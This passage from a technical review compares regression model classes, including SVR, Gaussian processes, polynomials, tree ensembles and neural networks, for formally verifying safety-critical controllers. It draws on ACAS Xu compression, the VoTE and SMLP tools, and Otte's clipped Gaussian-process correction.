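Surprisingly, all six SVR variants had higher error than plain linear regression (0.043). This may be because the numerical errors are small at most states and large at a few. SVR penalises errors beyond its tolerance linearly rather than quadratically, so a few large errors influence the fit less than in plain linear regression. Robust linear regression, which also gives outliers less weight, had the highest error, at 0.047. If this explanation is right, the ranking depends on the data and the chosen tolerance, and SVR is a poor choice where rare large errors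 matter most for safety.

Even the best model could not reliably correct the sign at the example state, where the discrepancy was 0.035. The GPR standard deviation is still useful for showing where nearby samples are few. Vertovec and colleagues propose using it to decide when a safety controller should take over, but their printed rule has the inequality reversed, so it would keep the ordinary controller running where the uncertainty is high.

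### A collision-avoidance table too large for SVR

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, chooses among five advisories, such as a weak left turn, by looking up their scores in a table. The table covers 120 million states and takes up more than 2 GB. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen wanted a version below 120 MB, small enough for existing certified avionics (*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2018).

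They rejected SVR without testing it, because the computation needed for training grows at least with the square of the number of examples. For this table, the square is about 1.4 × 10¹⁶. Exact GPR would need even more computation, about 3 × 10²³ operations. Splitting the table into 45 parts, as they later did for the networks, would reduce the SVR figure only to about 3 × 10¹⁴. An engineer could instead train SVR on a small subset of the states, and the paper gives no evidence that it would have been inaccurate. Local kernel models like those of ALKIA-X avoid the heavy training computation, but they store all their samples and so would not compress the table.

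Linear regression had a typical error of 17.9, about the standard deviation of the table's values, so it had learned almost nothing. Decision trees of up to 100 MB had errors above 3.0 and picked a different advisory from the table in more than 6% of states. A 2.4 MB neural network had an error of 0.92 and picked a different advisory in 2.0% of states.

Low average error was not enough to preserve the advisories, because the two best scores at a state are often almost equal. With ordinary squared-error training, the network kept only 72% to 74% of the table's turn advisories. Julian and colleagues then put a heavier penalty on errors that could change which score was highest, and the share rose to between 90% and 94%. Standard SVR treats errors in both directions alike, so it would probably need a similar change. A verifier should also check the chosen advisory, not just the error in each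 score.

The large network took 50 times as long as the table lookup. The 45 smaller networks that replaced it were 3% faster than the lookup. In 10 million simulated encounters they produced slightly fewer near-collisions than the table, but they reversed the direction of a turn more often.

### Why trees are easy to verify exactly

A decision tree compares one input at a time with a threshold. These comparisons divide the input region into boxes, and the tree returns a constant in each box. To prove a limit on the output, a program only has to compare each constant with the limit. If a constant violates the limit, every point in its box is a counterexample. The work grows in proportion to the number of boxes, and the program does not have to approximate any exponentials.

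An ensemble adds the outputs of many trees that divide the input range into different boxes. Suppose one tree returns −0.3 below x = 2 and 0.4 above it, and another returns 0.1 below x = 3 and −0.2 above it. Adding the two lowest values gives −0.5, which is too low to prove a lower limit of −0.48, but the trees never return those two values for the same input. Splitting the range at x = 2 shows that the sum is −0.2 on the lower part and at least 0.2 on the upper part, so the limit holds.

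The tool VoTE automates this process. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2021) describes how VoTE bounds the ensemble's output on a box. If the bound is inconclusive, VoTE splits the box along the boundaries of one tree and repeats these steps on each piece. Once it has used every tree, the output is constant on each remaining piece. VoTE is therefore sound and complete.

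The number of pieces can multiply with every tree, so large ensembles may still take too long to verify. On handwritten digits, with a limit of 60 seconds per image, VoTE checked the robustness of a 25-tree random forest on the whole test set in 3 seconds. With 75 trees of the same depth, it needed 7,860 seconds and left 84 images undecided. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* describes an SMT-based method whose running time grew by a factor of 10 to 100 with each extra level of tree depth.

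VoTE has also checked tree-ensemble versions of ACAS Xu. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani trained 45 ensembles of 200 trees each on the advisories of published ACAS Xu networks, after removing every training example that violated any of ten safety properties. VoTE still found 7 violations in 175 checks, so filtering the training data did not guarantee that the ensembles satisfied the properties. Most checks took about a second per ensemble, and the slowest took about ten minutes.

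These ensembles may be too large for the hardware Julian and colleagues had in mind. If every tree has its full 1,024 leaves and each leaf stores five four-byte scores, the 45 ensembles need about 184 MB.

Another drawback of trees in control is that their output jumps at every threshold. If a jump is larger than the change a robustness property permits, the property fails at that threshold however small the sensor error is. In a feedback loop, the command can switch back and forth when the state is close to a threshold.

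### SMLP: solutions that hold in a neighbourhood

Intel uses a tool called SMLP (Symbolic Machine Learning Prover) to analyse and optimise analog hardware, such as the transmitters and receivers that connect a chip to other devices. SMLP trains polynomial, tree and neural-network regression models on measured or simulated data and checks them with SMT solvers (Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin, 2024). The models at Intel have about 5 to 20 variables.

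SMLP divides these variables into knobs, which the designer sets once, and inputs, which vary during operation. Write M(p, x) for the model's output with knob settings p and inputs x. SMLP looks for settings p such that

M(p′, x) meets the requirement for every x and every p′ with ‖p′ − p‖ ≤ r.

The radius r allows for manufacturing variation, temperature changes and ageing. For example, suppose a model predicts a signal quality of 9 for knob settings from 4.0 to 4.2, 7 for settings from 5 to 8, and 2 everywhere else. An ordinary optimiser would choose 4.1. With a radius of 0.5, any setting from 5.5 to 7.5 guarantees a quality of 7, while 4.1 guarantees only 2.

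SMLP searches for such a setting in two alternating steps. An SMT solver finds a candidate, then searches for a counterexample among the inputs and nearby knob settings. If it finds one, SMLP excludes the settings around it and searches for another candidate. This procedure always terminates for a chosen numerical accuracy.

The radius covers variation in the knobs but not errors in the model. A solution may lie where there are few training points, so SMLP can take new samples of the real system near the solution and retrain the model. This makes the model more accurate there but does not bound its error. The example in the user manual, Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin's *SMLP* (2024), trains a tree of up to 15 levels on only ten data points, so the tree can memorise them. Even exact solver results about that tree can therefore reveal very little about the system.

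SMLP does not offer SVR or GPR, although its logic allows exponentials and two of the solvers its developers tried, MathSAT and ksmt, can handle them. Brauße and colleagues do not explain the omission. One likely reason is lower demand, since engineers have fitted polynomials to analog devices for decades, and trees and networks are now popular too. Another is computing time. Trees and ReLU networks need only linear arithmetic, whereas a Gaussian kernel model adds an exponential for every stored point, and SMLP may have to solve many queries for a single design. The omission suggests that kernel models are inconvenient for this kind of tool, but not that solvers cannot check them. An SVR model with a polynomial kernel expands into an ordinary polynomial, which SMLP's solvers can already process.

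### A readable formula with a clipped correction

An engineer can also limit the effect of a complicated model without analysing it. In 2013, Otte, in *Learning Regression Models with Guaranteed Error Bounds*, proposed adding a Gaussian process correction r(x) to a simple formula a(x) and clipping the correction to a fixed range:

f(x) = a(x) + max(min(r(x), γ), −γ).

The clip keeps the output within γ of the formula whatever the Gaussian process returns, so no solver has to search for a proof.

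Otte tested the design on the robot-arm data that Rasmussen and Williams had used. A program that searches for equations found a formula with 11 terms that uses only 9 of the 21 inputs. The formula alone had an error of 6.2% of the torque's variance. Adding a correction clipped at 5 lowered the error to 2.2%, one clipped at 10 lowered it to 1.3%, and one without a clip lowered it to 1.0%. The torque ranges from about −108 to 108, so a correction that was small relative to the torque range gave most of the improvement.

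Otte clips the correction because he thinks nobody can fully verify the Gaussian process. Branch and bound can now bound a Gaussian process mean in principle, but it would probably take far too long with 21 inputs and 4,000 stored points, so the clip is still useful.

Despite the paper's title, the guarantee limits how far the prediction can be from the formula's value, not from the true torque. The formula also needs its own check. One of its terms is 25.31 times an input measured in standard deviations. If that input is five standard deviations above its mean, that term alone is 127, more than any torque in the training data. Someone still has to prove a range for the formula or clip the final output as well, though proving a range for a formula with 11 terms is much easier than proving one for a Gaussian process.

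If the output is clipped, a limit on its range needs almost no further verification. The code still has to apply the clip correctly, because in some programs an invalid result from a failed calculation can pass through the comparisons unchanged.

Clipping the correction does not guarantee that the output is monotonic. For example, with the formula a(x) = 10x and γ = 1, if the correction falls from 1 to −1 between x = 0.50 and x = 0.55, the output falls from 6 to 4.5 even though the formula rises from 5 to 5.5. The clip guarantees the right order only for inputs at least 0.2 apart, where the formula rises by at least 2γ. Proving monotonicity for closer inputs requires analyzing the correction.

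Closed-loop safety depends on how much error the closed loop with the formula can tolerate. Consider the earlier plant x′ = 1.1x + u, with |x| ≤ 1 and the control law −0.8x. As with a learned MPC law, a correction clipped at 0.05 cannot push the state outside its limits but may keep it from settling at zero. If the correction is −0.05 for positive x and 0.05 for negative x, the state can swing between 0.038 and −0.038 forever. With a clip of 0.8, the correction could cancel the control action at x = 1 and make the next state 1.1, which is outside the limit. An engineer therefore has to prove that this loop tolerates any error up to γ. That proof does not involve the Gaussian process, so the correction can change later without invalidating it.

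### The classes side by side

The table combines these results with findings from earlier sections. Entries marked "Reasoning" are inferred from how the model works, not measured. The accuracy figures from Vertovec and colleagues come from a single test, so they can be compared with one another, but other entries in the same row may come from different tasks.

| | SVR | GPR | Polynomial | Tree ensemble | Neural network |
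|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (lower is better) | Vertovec and colleagues: 0.046 | Vertovec and colleagues: 0.027 | Vertovec and colleagues: 0.042 | Vertovec and colleagues: 0.033 | Sastry V M and colleagues: 0.35 on the diesel engine, against 0.44 for SVR |
| Stored size | Reasoning: one coefficient and one input vector per support vector | Otte: 4,000 training points for the robot arm | Otte: 11 terms for the robot arm | Reasoning: about 184 MB for ACAS Xu | Julian and colleagues: 2.4 MB for ACAS Xu |
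| Prediction time | Sastry V M and colleagues: 34 times the physics-based models, memory included | Rasmussen and Williams: about n²/2 operations for the variance | Reasoning: a few multiplications per term | Reasoning: one comparison per level of each tree | Sastry V M and colleagues: 20% below the physics-based models, memory included |
| Uncertainty estimate | Scampicchio and colleagues: none built in | Rasmussen and Williams: standard deviation at every input | Reasoning: none in the formula, though least squares can supply one | Reasoning: none built in | Reasoning: none in a standard regression network |
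| Solver support | Ranzato and Zanella: SAVer, for classifiers | Patanè and colleagues: branch and bound for mean and variance | Brauße and colleagues: SMT solvers | Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani: VoTE | Brauße and colleagues: SMT solvers and dedicated tools |
| Guarantee about the formula | Ranzato and Zanella: sound, not complete | Patanè and colleagues: bounds to any chosen accuracy | Tarski: exact, given enough time | Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani: sound and complete | Brauße and colleagues: exact with SMT solvers, possible rounding errors with dedicated tools |

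### Mature tools or simpler formulas

Most research on verifying learned models concerns neural networks. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, February 2026) reviews 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025. Almost all concern neural networks or reinforcement learning, and none of the review's application categories covers kernel models, polynomials or trees. Only two studies fall under regression. Both verify neural networks, and one checks monotonicity in an avionics system.

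The review probably overstates the imbalance. Its search terms include "neural network" and "reinforcement learning" but no kernel or tree methods, so papers on those methods could appear only if they matched general terms like "machine learning". However, *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, which covers support vector machines and trees, also found that most formal methods target neural networks.

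This concentration gives engineers who choose a network a practical advantage. Network verification tools compete every year on shared problems, which helps expose errors and lets engineers compare the tools' speeds. These tools have handled bearing estimators with thousands of neurons, while the published tests of SAVer and CAISAR on support vector models cover only classifiers. But Newcomb and Ochoa list scalability as a major gap and note that most experiments use small or medium-sized networks. Brauße and colleagues note that most dedicated network tools compute in floating-point arithmetic, where errors can accumulate quickly.

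Verifying a simple formula requires less capable tools. An assessor can read a quadratic with two inputs, check its range by hand and confirm the result with an exact solver. Some researchers convert neural networks into simpler formulas for this reason. One study in the 2026 review encloses a neural-network controller in a polynomial approximation and then searches for a barrier certificate for the polynomial.

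The size of a trained model and its number of inputs can matter more for verification than its class, so kernel models are not always easy to verify. A Gaussian SVR model with ten support vectors and two inputs is easy to bound, but one with thousands of support vectors is harder to verify than the diesel engine's 15-neuron network.

GPR's main advantage, its link to an error bound, is also available to the other classes. The method given earlier for SVR, which uses a separate Gaussian process only to bound the deployed model's error, works equally well for a polynomial, a tree ensemble or a network under the same assumptions.
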